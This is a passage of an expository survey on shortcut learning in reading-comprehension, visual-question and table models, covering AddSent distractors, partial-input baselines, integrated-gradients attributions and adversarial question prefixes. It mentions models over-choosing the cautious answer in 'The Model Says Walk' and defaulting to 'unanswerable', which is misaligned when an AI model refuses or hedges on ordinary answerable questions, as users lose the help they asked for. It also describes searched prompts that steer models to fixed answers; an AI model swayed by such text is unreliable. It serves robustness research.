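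2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. Use hand-written grammar rules to turn the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five online workers correct the sentence independently, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

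AddSent then tries all the approved versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks an approved version at random. The table gives F1 scores on 1,000 SQuAD questions.

| | Original passages | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Humans | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The human score on AddSent is misleadingly low because it is based on the worst result from up to five groups of people, and one of those groups may well make a mistake even on an unchanged passage. On AddOneSent, which gives a fairer comparison, the models lost 28.8 points and people lost 3.4.

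Jia and Liang looked closely at four of the models. When an added sentence turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang call the models' weakness overstability, meaning that a model responds the same way even when a change in wording has changed the meaning.

Other details also point to word matching. The BiDAF ensemble was more likely to answer correctly despite the added sentence when the original passage repeated part of the question exactly. The question and passage shared a run of four words in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. It also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves less overlap between the question and the added sentence. Mudrakarta and colleagues later used attributions to predict when AddSent would succeed.

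But word matching is only part of the explanation. Jia and Liang also searched for meaningless strings of words that would mislead each of the four models. Strings that could include the question's words cut the average F1 from 75.7% to 6.7%. Strings built only from common English words still cut it to 46.1%.

Training on altered passages improved accuracy on the same kind of alteration, but accuracy fell sharply when the alteration changed. A single BiDAF model trained this way scored 70.4% on AddSent, compared with 34.8% for one trained on ordinary data. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model's score dropped to 39.2%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) gives the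 same diagnosis and proposes training on more varied added sentences.

### Leaving out the passage or the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran partial-input tests on several reading datasets. To test a passage-only model, they assigned questions to passages at random so the questions carried no useful information. To test a question-only model, they replaced the passage. When a dataset required the answer to come from the passage, the replacement was random words with the possible answers scattered among them.

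The table gives some of their results, as F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets. The type of network varies between datasets. In Who-did-What, the Children's Book Test and the CNN dataset of news articles, the model has to fill in a missing word. bAbI is a set of 20 artificial tasks with a vocabulary of only 150 words.

| Dataset | Passage and question | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
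| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| bAbI, task 18 | 93 | 91 | 53 |

The most extreme results are for bAbI, where the question alone was enough for 91% accuracy on task 18, two points less than with the passage as well. On task 3, the network did 21 points better with random questions than with the real ones. It had evidently failed to learn the intended rule from the full data, so its 39% accuracy with the real questions is a poor measure of how hard the task is.

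SQuAD looks much better. The question-only score is no higher than the 4% expected from random guessing, and the passage-only model keeps 14% of the full model's above-chance score ((14.8 − 4) / (79.1 − 4)). Kaushik and Lipton conclude that SQuAD is unusually well designed.

Their result is compatible with Jia and Liang's, because matching words between a question and a passage requires both. A model that relies entirely on word matching would fail if either one were removed, as would a careful reader. Partial-input tests can therefore show that a dataset can be solved without the passage or without the question, but they can't detect a shortcut that combines the two.

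### Answers in the first sentence

A model can also learn where in a passage answers tend to be. In SQuAD, the answer is in the first sentence for 32% of the training questions (28,263 of 87,599). In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on only those questions and tested it on SQuAD's ordinary development set.

BERT trained only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage had an F1 of 37.48%, compared with 85.06% for BERT trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. The first model scored 85.81% when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12% when it was anywhere else. Shuffling the sentences in its training passages raised its overall score to 81.90%, so the main problem was the position of the answers, not the kind of question asked about opening sentences.

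BERT trained on all of SQuAD didn't have this weakness, scoring 88.68% when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.61% when it was elsewhere. Preferring the first sentence would have helped little in training, because two thirds of the answers were in other sentences. The experiment shows that BERT readily learns a position rule when every training example follows it, but ordinary SQuAD training doesn't produce such a rule.

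### Questions meant to need two passages

Word matching is harder when a question requires facts from two places. HotpotQA has about 113,000 such questions. In the standard version, each question comes with the two Wikipedia paragraphs it was written from and eight others that are supposed to be irrelevant.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a BERT model that processes each of the ten paragraphs separately, so it can't combine information across them. For each paragraph, it predicts an answer and estimates whether the paragraph contains one. The final answer comes from the paragraph rated most likely to contain one. This model got an F1 of 67.08%, close to the 69.76% of the best system on the leaderboard for that version.

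One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was set up to protect. A model is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can ignore the reserve. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, beginning with the question word, their model still scored 52.13%.

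People can also often answer these questions without one of the two paragraphs they are meant to require. On 200 questions, people scored 87.37% with all ten paragraphs and 82.06% when one of the two necessary paragraphs was missing. Min and colleagues sorted another 100 questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the irrelevant paragraphs offered no credible alternative answer; in 26, part of the question was enough to identify the answer; and 8 were simple questions. The remaining 4 had faulty or ambiguous answers.

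Questions that compare two things were harder for the single-paragraph model, which did little better than chance on them. To say whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, for example, a model normally needs both birth dates.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested whether a model that received all ten paragraphs together also used shortcuts. One question is about an award that footballer Kasper Schmeichel's father won in 1992. A model should first identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, but it can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", just by looking for the other words in the question. They found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 linked questions.

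To block this shortcut, they copied the paragraph containing the answer, changed the answer and replaced the name that connected the paragraph to the rest of the question. For example, the copy might say that somebody else was voted the best defender. With four such copies among the paragraphs, a standard model's exact-match score fell from 42.32% to 26.67%. In 96.3% of the new errors, the model's answer included text from an added paragraph. In 50 altered examples that were checked, no fake answer contradicted the real one.

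Making the irrelevant paragraphs more misleading doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Min and colleagues chose the eight that their own model rated most likely to contain the answer, which lowered its F1 from 67.08% to 46.84%. After retraining on paragraphs chosen the same way, the model reached an F1 of 60.10%, although it still could not combine information from two paragraphs.

### Large language models

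Large language models write an answer instead of marking a span in the passage, so they can also make the error of giving an answer learned in pretraining when the passage supports a different one.

Ordinary changes in a passage's wording reduce performance only slightly overall, even for older models. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD passages with later versions of the same Wikipedia paragraphs and kept only questions whose answers still appeared. Sixteen BERT-like models lost at most 1% of their F1 on the original SQuAD. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions, the largest loss on answerable questions was 3.06%.

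Wu and colleagues tested large language models, including GPT-4o and several open models, on questions that the BERT-type models had answered correctly before an edit but not after it. The large models struggled too, while people were almost unaffected by the edits. The edits left the sentence containing the answer unchanged in 34.5% of the harmful cases and 71.5% of the harmless ones, so the wording around the answer seems to matter. The researchers chose questions that had misled weaker models, so the results show that the weakness persists but don't measure how common it is.

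Plausible evidence for a wrong answer is a more serious problem. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) gave language models questions that required information from several pieces of text, along with evidence for a second answer that only minor details ruled out. This evidence affected both open and commercial models, including GPT-4, so the weakness that Jiang and Bansal exposed persisted in much larger models. Neither study repeats AddSent, so their results can't be compared directly with the 28.8 points that the 2017 models lost.

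NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", tests more directly whether models rely on word overlap. According to *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), it hides one relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks about it in different words. For example, the question might ask who has visited Dresden, while the hidden sentence says only that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. The model can't find that sentence by searching for "Dresden", so it has to know where the opera house is.

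This makes the model depend on its general knowledge, which the text may contradict. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adds a second sentence to NoLiMa's texts that either agrees or conflicts with real-world facts. In the Dresden example, such a sentence could place the opera house in another city. The models must also cite the sentences that support their answers, in texts of up to a million characters. This helps to distinguish models that used the text from those that answered from memory. As its title indicates, the paper identifies finding the evidence as the main difficulty, and this is also the step where shared words help most.

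A recent experiment without passages suggests that newer models can still follow an obvious cue too readily. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues asked models questions such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on questions with a hidden requirement, and 61.5% when something had to be present at the destination.

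Li and colleagues also point out that a model could get these questions right just by preferring the cautious option. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the requirement and reverses the best answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option almost every time it was needed, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't. GPT-5.4 chose it 92% of the time when it was needed and 31% of the time when it wasn't, compared with 96% and 10% for people.

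Pairs would also be useful for distracting passages. The retrained BiDAF model looked robust because the last sentence of every altered passage was false. If half the test passages had ended with the correct answer instead, ignoring the last sentence would have lowered the model's score.

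## Which words of a question do models use?

Jia and Liang altered passages and left the questions unchanged. Mudrakarta and colleagues mostly altered the questions, using attributions to choose which words to change. They tested three models that other researchers had designed for questions about images, tables and passages, and did not retrain the models on the altered questions.

### Integrated gradients

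Mudrakarta and colleagues calculated attributions with integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The method compares the real input with an uninformative baseline, such as a black image for a model that recognises objects in images. As their baseline, Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question, consisting only of padding, and kept the same image, table or passage.

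A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, so it is possible to move gradually from the empty question to the real one. At each point along the way, the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one of those numbers changes. The attribution for number *i* adds up the gradients along the whole path:

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ*] dα

Here *F* is the probability of the model's answer, *x* is the real input, *x′* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of all the numbers that represent it.

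Suppose a question has only two words, "color" and "dog", and the model represents each with a single number, 0 if the word is absent and 1 if it is present. For a photograph of a black dog, let the probability of the answer "black" be

*F* = 0.1 + 0.5*c* + 0.2*cd*,

where *c* stands for "color" and *d* for "dog". The probability is 0.1 for the empty question and 0.8 for the full one. On the path between them, both numbers equal α. The gradient for "color" is 0.5 + 0.2α, which averages 0.6, and the gradient for "dog" is 0.2α, which averages 0.1. The attributions are therefore 0.6 and 0.1. They add up to 0.7, the full change in the output.

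Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. The gradient at the real input alone would not guarantee it. In their example, an output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input would get no credit for the rise.

A word's attribution also differs from the effect of deleting it. Deleting "dog" in the example lowers the probability by 0.2, from 0.8 to 0.6. The word's attribution is only 0.1, because the method splits the last term, which applies only when both words are present, equally between them. The 0.1 that the model reaches from the photograph alone is not attributed to either word.

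### One word and half the accuracy

Kazemi and Elqursh (2017) presented the image model in *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* as a simple network that slightly outscored earlier ones. It picks from the 3,000 most common training answers and scored 61.1% on the VQA v1 validation questions.

One of these questions was "How symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The model correctly answered "very", but only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attributions. It gave the same answer when asked how "spherical" the bricks were or how fast they were "speaking". Across the dataset, words like "there", "what", "how" and "doing" often had high attributions, while informative nouns often had very low ones.

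Mudrakarta and colleagues call this weakness overstability, as Jia and Liang did for passages, and measured it as follows:

1. Find the words with the highest attributions in each question.
2. Rank all words by how often they appear among these.
3. Keep only the words at the top of the ranking and delete all the others from every question.
4. Measure the accuracy, and repeat with more or fewer words.

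With only one word of its 5,305-word vocabulary, "color", the model kept more than half of its accuracy. The next five words were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the model uses such words to identify the type of answer, then chooses among the few answers of that type that it can give for the image.

With every word except "color" deleted, the model could keep more than half its accuracy just by answering colour questions about as well as usual and giving a default answer to everything else. Deleting the other words leaves most questions empty, and the model kept 44.3% of its accuracy even when every question was empty. The word "color" therefore had to add only about 3.5 percentage points to reach half the original accuracy. According to the dataset paper by Agrawal and colleagues, 8.98% of questions begin with "what color", and a network that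 used both image and question scored 43.53% on them, which adds 3.9 points to accuracy over the whole dataset.

In another test, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently had low attribution, such as "tweet", "childhood" or "copyrights". Averaged over ten nouns, the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. But a question about the colour of a tweet has no right answer, and the colour of the most prominent object may be as good a guess as any. The researchers also chose nouns that the model gave little weight, so more familiar ones might have changed more answers. A stricter test would replace the subject with another object in the same photograph for which the correct answer is different.

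They also began the questions with phrases that added nothing to the meaning. Some contained words the model relied on, and others, used as controls, contained words with low attributions.

| Phrase before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| Correct with all three of these phrases | 19.0% |
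| "tell me" (control) | 51.3% |
| "answer this" (control) | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" (control) | 49.8% |
| Correct with all three controls | 46.9% |

In the 19% figure, a question counts as failed if any of the three phrases leads to a wrong answer, so a user who always began with the same phrase would see higher accuracy. When each phrase was tested separately, accuracy fell by 27.9 points on average, compared with 8.8 for the control phrases. The strict counting rule can't explain the whole difference, since accuracy with the controls was still 46.9% under the same rule. Attributions therefore helped to find harmful phrases. But even "tell me" lowered accuracy by about ten points, so the model also handled unfamiliar openings poorly in general.

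### Does the model ignore the image or the question?

Mudrakarta and colleagues concluded from the test with empty questions that the model is "largely reliant on the image". Agrawal and colleagues wrote, after re-splitting the VQA data, that models rely so heavily on language priors that they ignore the image. Both papers describe networks from the same period trained on the same kind of data, so it would be surprising if both were right.

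The 44.3% is a share of the model's original accuracy of 61.1%, so its accuracy with the image alone is 27.1%. Always answering "yes" scores 27.38% on the same validation questions. The result is therefore no evidence that the image helped.

In their dataset paper, Agrawal and colleagues report scores for all four combinations of inputs, using simpler networks and a different part of the dataset.

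| | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| Without the image | 29.66% (always "yes") | 50.39% |
| With the image | 28.13% | 57.75% |

On its own, the image was worth slightly less than nothing. The question on its own raised the score by 20.7 points, and adding the image to the question raised it by another 7.4. How much credit each input gets depends on which one comes first. The Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory, averages over both orders:

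- question: (20.73 + 29.62) / 2 = 25.2 points
- image: (−1.53 + 7.36) / 2 = 2.9 points

By this measure, about 90% of the improvement over always answering "yes" came from the question. These networks relied mainly on the question, although adding the image still raised their scores by more than seven points.

Integrated gradients can't show whether the model uses the image, because the baseline contains the same image as the real input. They show which words of the question made a difference, and the two papers agree on this. The top-ranked words, such as "color", "many" and "how", are mostly those that define question types, and VQA-CP breaks the link between question types and their usual answers. A model that answers "white" to every question beginning "What color is the" ignores both the image and the object's name, so "ignores the image" and "ignores most of the question" can describe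 the same shortcut.

A model might always report the colour of the most prominent object, whatever object the question names. It would then use the image but ignore the noun, much as Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect. Replacing the noun can't distinguish this rule from always answering "white", since the answer stays the same under both. Changing the image as well would distinguish them. In Goyal and colleagues' test with pairs of similar images, the model often gave both images the same answer, which is compatible with both kinds of rule.

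### Later attributions for visual questions

*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) tests similar phrases on VizWiz, a dataset of questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. Many of the questions can't be answered, often because the photograph is unsuitable. Halbe computed attributions for one model on VQA v2 and tested the resulting phrases on two other models, so the attack did not require attributions from the model being attacked.

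One of the two, Pythia, scored 53% on ordinary questions and 35.43% on empty ones. Putting "in not many words" and "what is the answer to" before each question lowered the score to 38.16%, which removed 84% of the gain from having the question. In one of Halbe's examples, the phrase "in not many words" changed a model's answer about the colour of a fruit to "1". The word "many" had high attribution, probably because it usually signals a counting question.

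When Halbe instead substituted low-attribution words that changed a question's meaning, Pythia mostly answered "unanswerable". With about half the words removed, accuracy dropped to around 46%, and 72% of the answers were "unanswerable". Halbe counts this as robustness, but Pythia already gave that answer to 58% of the ordinary questions, and to 97% when the strongest prefix was added. It may simply return its most common answer when the wording is unfamiliar, which seems cautious if the question is absurd but is a mistake if someone has only added a polite phrase.

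*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) compared the contributions of image and text in vision-language models. It computed a Shapley value for each piece of text and each image patch, then summed the absolute values separately for text and image. On 100 VQA questions, text accounted for between 85% and 97% of the total in four 7-billion-parameter models.

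A high share for text does not by itself show that a model uses a shortcut. Suppose a perfect model answers a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Without the question, the probability of the correct answer is close to 0, because the question could be anything. With the question alone it is 0.5, and with both inputs it is 1. The question's Shapley value is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 and the image's is 0.25, so even a perfect model gets 75% of its score from the text. Parcalabescu and Frank divided the input into many small pieces instead of two large ones, so 75% isn't an exact benchmark for their figures, but the example suggests that 50% would be the wrong benchmark.

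They also found that the image influenced the models' explanations more than their answers. The text's share was 1 to 30 points lower for explanations. An explanation can therefore draw on parts of the image that had little influence on the answer.

Two papers compare how much the image and the text contribute, which the empty-question baseline doesn't allow. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a two-part Shapley calculation like the one above to divide credit between the image and the text, and scales the scores of the individual image pieces to match. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses integrated gradients with a baseline that replaces the user's text with padding and the image with a black one. Both inputs change along the path, so both receive attributions.

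### Tables that happen to be in the right order

The table model that Mudrakarta and colleagues examined, Neural Programmer, answers a question by building a four-step program, choosing an operator and a column at each step. For example, to find the person with the lowest score, it could start with all the rows, pick the one with the minimum in the score column, and print the name from that row. Its training used only the final answers, so a wrong program that happened to give the right answer earned full credit. It scored 33.5% on the validation questions from Pasupat and Liang's dataset of Wikipedia tables.

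For the question "Which nation earned the most gold medals?", the model's program left out the last row, took the first of the remaining rows and printed the nation. The answer was right because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals and the winner wasn't in the last row. When the question was empty, the model chose the maximum operator and applied it to the column of total medals. With the real question, it chose the right column but used an operator that works only if the rows are in the right order.

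The attributions for choosing the first row give some idea of how this happened. The word "most" counted against this choice (−0.62), as it should. The word "gold" (0.98) and a separate input that marks which column names match the question (1.96) counted in its favour. With the smaller negative scores for the other words, the attributions add up to 0.99, so by completeness the probability of choosing the first row rose from almost 0 to almost 1.

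To see how often the model depended on such accidents, Mudrakarta and colleagues tested it on altered versions of the validation tables, which Pasupat and Liang had described in 2016. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%, so almost a third of the model's correct answers seem to have depended on the original arrangement. Row order may be a legitimate guide for a few questions, such as those about which event comes after another in a list.

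Neural Programmer's programs also depended on a table's columns. Even when the question was empty, they tended to leave out the last row of tables with columns such as "rank", "gold", "silver" and "bronze". Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest that the model learned this because medal tables often end with a row of totals, which would otherwise have the highest value in every comparison. But column names don't show whether a table has such a row, and if it doesn't, the program may leave out a real country.

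They report that 36.9% of the operators the model chose for real questions matched those it chose for the same table with no question, and take this as a sign that the model relies heavily on the table. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many operators would match by chance. All the programs produced with no question begin with the same operator, and nearly all end with the one that prints a cell, so programs for unrelated questions could also match in some steps.

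The model kept more than half of its accuracy with only five words from the question, plus the input that marks matching columns. Four of the five were "many", "number", "after" and "total", and the other was a marker that part of the question matches an entry in the table. "After" and "total" carry meaning in questions about tables, so this ranking looks more sensible than the one for questions about images.

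Some less meaningful words also affected which operators the model chose. For "What ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operator that moves to the next row, and deleting it led to a wrong answer. Deleting words such as "at", "the" and "is" from the questions lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. This is a realistic problem because people often leave out such words when they type a search.

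Added phrases did much more damage, especially at the end of a question.

| Added phrase | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| "in not a lot of words" | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| "if its all the same" | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| "in not many words" | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| "one way or another" | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| "please answer" (control) | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| "do you know" (control) | 31.2% | 29.5% |

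These phrases contain words that trigger operators. For example, "not" triggers the operators for the next row, the last row and the minimum. When a question counted as correct only if the answer stayed correct with each of the four phrases, accuracy was 3.3%, compared with 27.1% for the two controls. The smaller number of controls explains little of this gap, since accuracy was 5.6% with just the first two phrases.

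### Predicting which added sentences mislead a model

Jia and Liang's AddSent attack on reading comprehension models adds a sentence after the passage that is meant to mislead the model. Mudrakarta and colleagues asked whether attributions could explain why some of these sentences succeed and others don't. Their model had an F1 of 84.6% on SQuAD.

When a question asked who was Count of Melfi, adding "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" to the passage misled the model, but adding "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not. "Melfi" had a high attribution, so a sentence without it was apparently too unlike the question. Changing a word with low attribution was likely to make no difference. In a question about what happened after Super Bowl XXIV, "Super" had a low attribution, and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" misled the model.

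They then took 1,000 attacks on questions that the model had answered correctly. Of these, 508 misled the model. Attacks failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective with high attribution, and 40% of the time otherwise. These percentages imply that about 400 of the attacks lacked such a word. Predicting failure for those attacks and success for the rest would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting success.

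The rule is useful but far from precise. Attributions may not explain all of its success. A sentence that lacks an important noun from the question probably shares fewer words with the question overall, and Jia and Liang had already found that word overlap matters. A comparison with nouns chosen at random would show how much the attributions add. Mudrakarta and colleagues repaired the five failed attacks by restoring words with high attributions, but in three of them they also moved the sentence to the start of the passage, which could have helped by itself.

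### Irrelevant text in prompts

Newer models were trained on far more varied text than the three models Mudrakarta and colleagues tested, so a phrase like "in not many words" may not make them answer wrongly. But two studies from 2026 found that other irrelevant text can change their answers.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added random Wikipedia passages after yes/no questions about images. They tested four open vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, 2.3–20.5% of the answers changed. The range widened to 2.3–42.0% when a sentence introduced the passage as a caption possibly related to the image.

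The largest effect was on Qwen2-VL-7B, which changed 4.3% of its answers on the benchmark MME when the passage had no introduction and 42.0% when it had one. With the introduction, the share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 points, so almost every change was from "yes" to "no". The introduction makes this a less pure test of irrelevant text, because if a model is told that a caption may describe a picture, and the caption doesn't mention a dog, that is weak evidence that there is no dog. There is less reason to change an answer when the passage has no introduction.

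Wang and colleagues also measured how firmly the models held each answer, using the margin

*m* = log P(yes) − log P(no).

A positive margin means that the model answers "yes". They found that the margin with the added passage was close to a straight-line function of the margin without it, *a* × *m* + *b*. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a set of questions about which objects are in an image, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05 when the passage had no introduction. A "yes" then survives only if

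0.55*m* − 1.05 > 0, or *m* > 1.91.

A margin of 1.91 corresponds to a probability of 87% for "yes" and 13% for "no". According to the fitted line, the passage changes every "yes" below that margin to "no" and never changes a "no" to "yes". The model was confident enough in most of its answers that only 2.3% changed.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin shrinks because of how these models distribute attention. The attention weights must add up to one, so any added text takes some weight away from the image and the question. Passages with their words shuffled had much the same effect as passages left in order. This fits their explanation, which doesn't depend on what the passages mean. The researchers call it a first-order account and don't claim to have established the cause.

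In *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026), the irrelevant text was a system prompt, the general instructions that precede a user's question. The researchers searched for effective prompts in this way:

1. Ask a language model to write 24 prompts in some unrelated style or persona, and reject any that contain words from a list connected with the task.
2. Measure how accurately the target model answers training questions with each prompt.
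3. Have the language model write 24 variations on the best five prompts, and repeat this for three rounds.
4. Choose the prompt that does best on separate validation questions, and measure its accuracy on test questions.

Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks with the resulting irrelevant prompts, compared with 60.1% for the best standard prompting method not tuned to the benchmarks and 68.0% for a method that optimises relevant instructions. For three smaller models, the best of the ordinary methods did slightly better than the irrelevant prompts.

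Some of the gain for Qwen3.5-27B may have little to do with reasoning. With the standard prompts, it scored only 47–83% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, which is low for a model of its size and date. Perhaps some of its answers were cut short or in a format the grading program couldn't parse, and the search found prompts that avoided this. Prompts that were mostly gibberish, with a few readable words about the answer format, did just as well on GPQA's science questions (55.2%, compared with 54.4% for the readable prompts).

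Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that made models choose option A regardless of the question. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose A 99.7% of the time on GPQA, compared with 92.2% when the researchers simply told it to pick the first answer. The researchers had asked for prompts with themes of being first, so the prompts weren't wholly irrelevant. With gibberish prompts, the model chose A only 56.7% of the time, so the meaning of the words mattered.

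Like the phrases that Mudrakarta and colleagues added, these prompts came from a deliberate search for text that affects a particular model. Wang and colleagues' random passages are therefore a better guide to how often irrelevant text affects a model by chance. Most of the prompts also worked poorly on benchmarks other than the one they were found for. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on GSM8K with a prompt found for that benchmark, but 14.2% with one found for MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test. Neither study included a model with more than 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

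## What do these tests prove about a model?

Researchers draw four common inferences from shortcut tests about how a model works. Each inference depends on an assumption that can be false.

### When part of the input is enough

Blind models answer many visual questions correctly, and BERT chose many correct options after training without passages. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that success on partial input shows that the data contain a cue, but not that other models use it. A model trained on the full input may have learned a different rule, so these results do not prove that it ignores the image or the passage.

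*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested the assumption on natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, the premises are image captions and online workers wrote the hypotheses. The wording of the hypotheses contains annotation artefacts, regularities that often reveal the label. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, scored 70% when trained on hypotheses alone and 91% when trained on both sentences.

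To find out whether the second model used the premise, they changed the premise and kept the hypothesis:

1. Select test pairs that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model labels correctly.
2. Rewrite the premise so that a different label becomes correct.
3. Have a second person label the new pair without seeing the old label or the intended one.
4. Test the model that trained on both sentences, without retraining it.

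In one example, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise says she walks an ox in a green field, so the correct label is contradiction. The label changes to entailment in the edited version, where the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same label both times.

There were 300 edited SNLI pairs, 50 for each possible change of label. The table gives the model's accuracy on them.

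| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | |

The average is 73%, and RoBERTa scored about the same on 300 edited examples from a related task. The word-counting model, which also received both sentences, scored 16% on the SNLI pairs, so simple word patterns don't explain RoBERTa's result. RoBERTa used the premise, even on pairs chosen because they were easy to guess.

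The model may still have relied partly on the artefacts. Srikanth and Rudinger write that its accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was 42% on neutral pairs that became entailments after editing. Its average accuracy on the edited pairs was also well below the 91% for ordinary pairs, though the edited pairs may have been harder.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced one part of an example with the corresponding part of a randomly chosen example and counted how often the model's answer changed. Depending on the model, 97–100% of answers changed on RTE, a small NLI dataset, but only 47–82% changed on MNLI, a larger one. Some models therefore often ignored the premise on MNLI.

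On VQA v2, the vision-language model BLIP changed 65.1% of its answers when it received a different image and 89.6% when it received a different question. These figures show more sensitivity to the text than to the image, although Elazar and colleagues write that the models are more attentive to images. Some answers should stay the same when the image changes, since "no" is often still correct for a random photograph. A manual check found this in 4 of 25 cases with a new image. A perfect model would therefore change about 84% of its answers, about 19 percentage points more than BLIP did.

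On SQuAD 2.0, the models detected at least 97.6% of mismatched question-passage pairs. But a model that only matches words would also pass this test, because a random passage seldom shares many words with the question. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Jia and Liang's experiments with misleading sentences showed that a model can use both the question and the passage and still take a shortcut.

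Accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't show how much a model uses each part of the input. T5-large scored 89.3% on MNLI both before and after training on additional examples with mismatched sentences. But after that training, it changed its answer in 99.7% of cases where the premise changed, up from 71.5%.

The same uncertainty applies to newer models. In their study of reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues found that, without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command-R scored about as well on SuperGPQA when given only the options as when given the full question. The models may have relied on the options in both cases, but they could also have reached similar scores by getting different questions right. With reasoning, the gap between the two scores widened noticeably.

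### When part of the input is not enough

A dataset can have shortcuts even if a partial-input model does no better than chance on it, because some shortcuts may not be visible in the part of the input the model receives. The dataset's builders may then wrongly conclude that it has none. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) constructs two versions of SNLI with shortcuts of this kind.

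The first dataset contains three copies of every premise-hypothesis pair. Each copy has a different label, and the name of that label replaces the premise. Every hypothesis appears equally often with each label, so a hypothesis-only model can't beat chance. A model that also sees the premise can get everything right by copying the label from it.

A premise-only test would reveal that trick, so the second version splits the clue between the two sentences, adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis.

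| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so a model can work out the label from both code words together but learns nothing about it from either one alone. A hypothesis-only model could still use SNLI's existing artefacts in the rest of the sentence. To rule this out, the paper describes a dataset that contains only the nine pairs of code words. No partial-input model can beat chance on this dataset, but a model that sees both words can get every label right without understanding any language.

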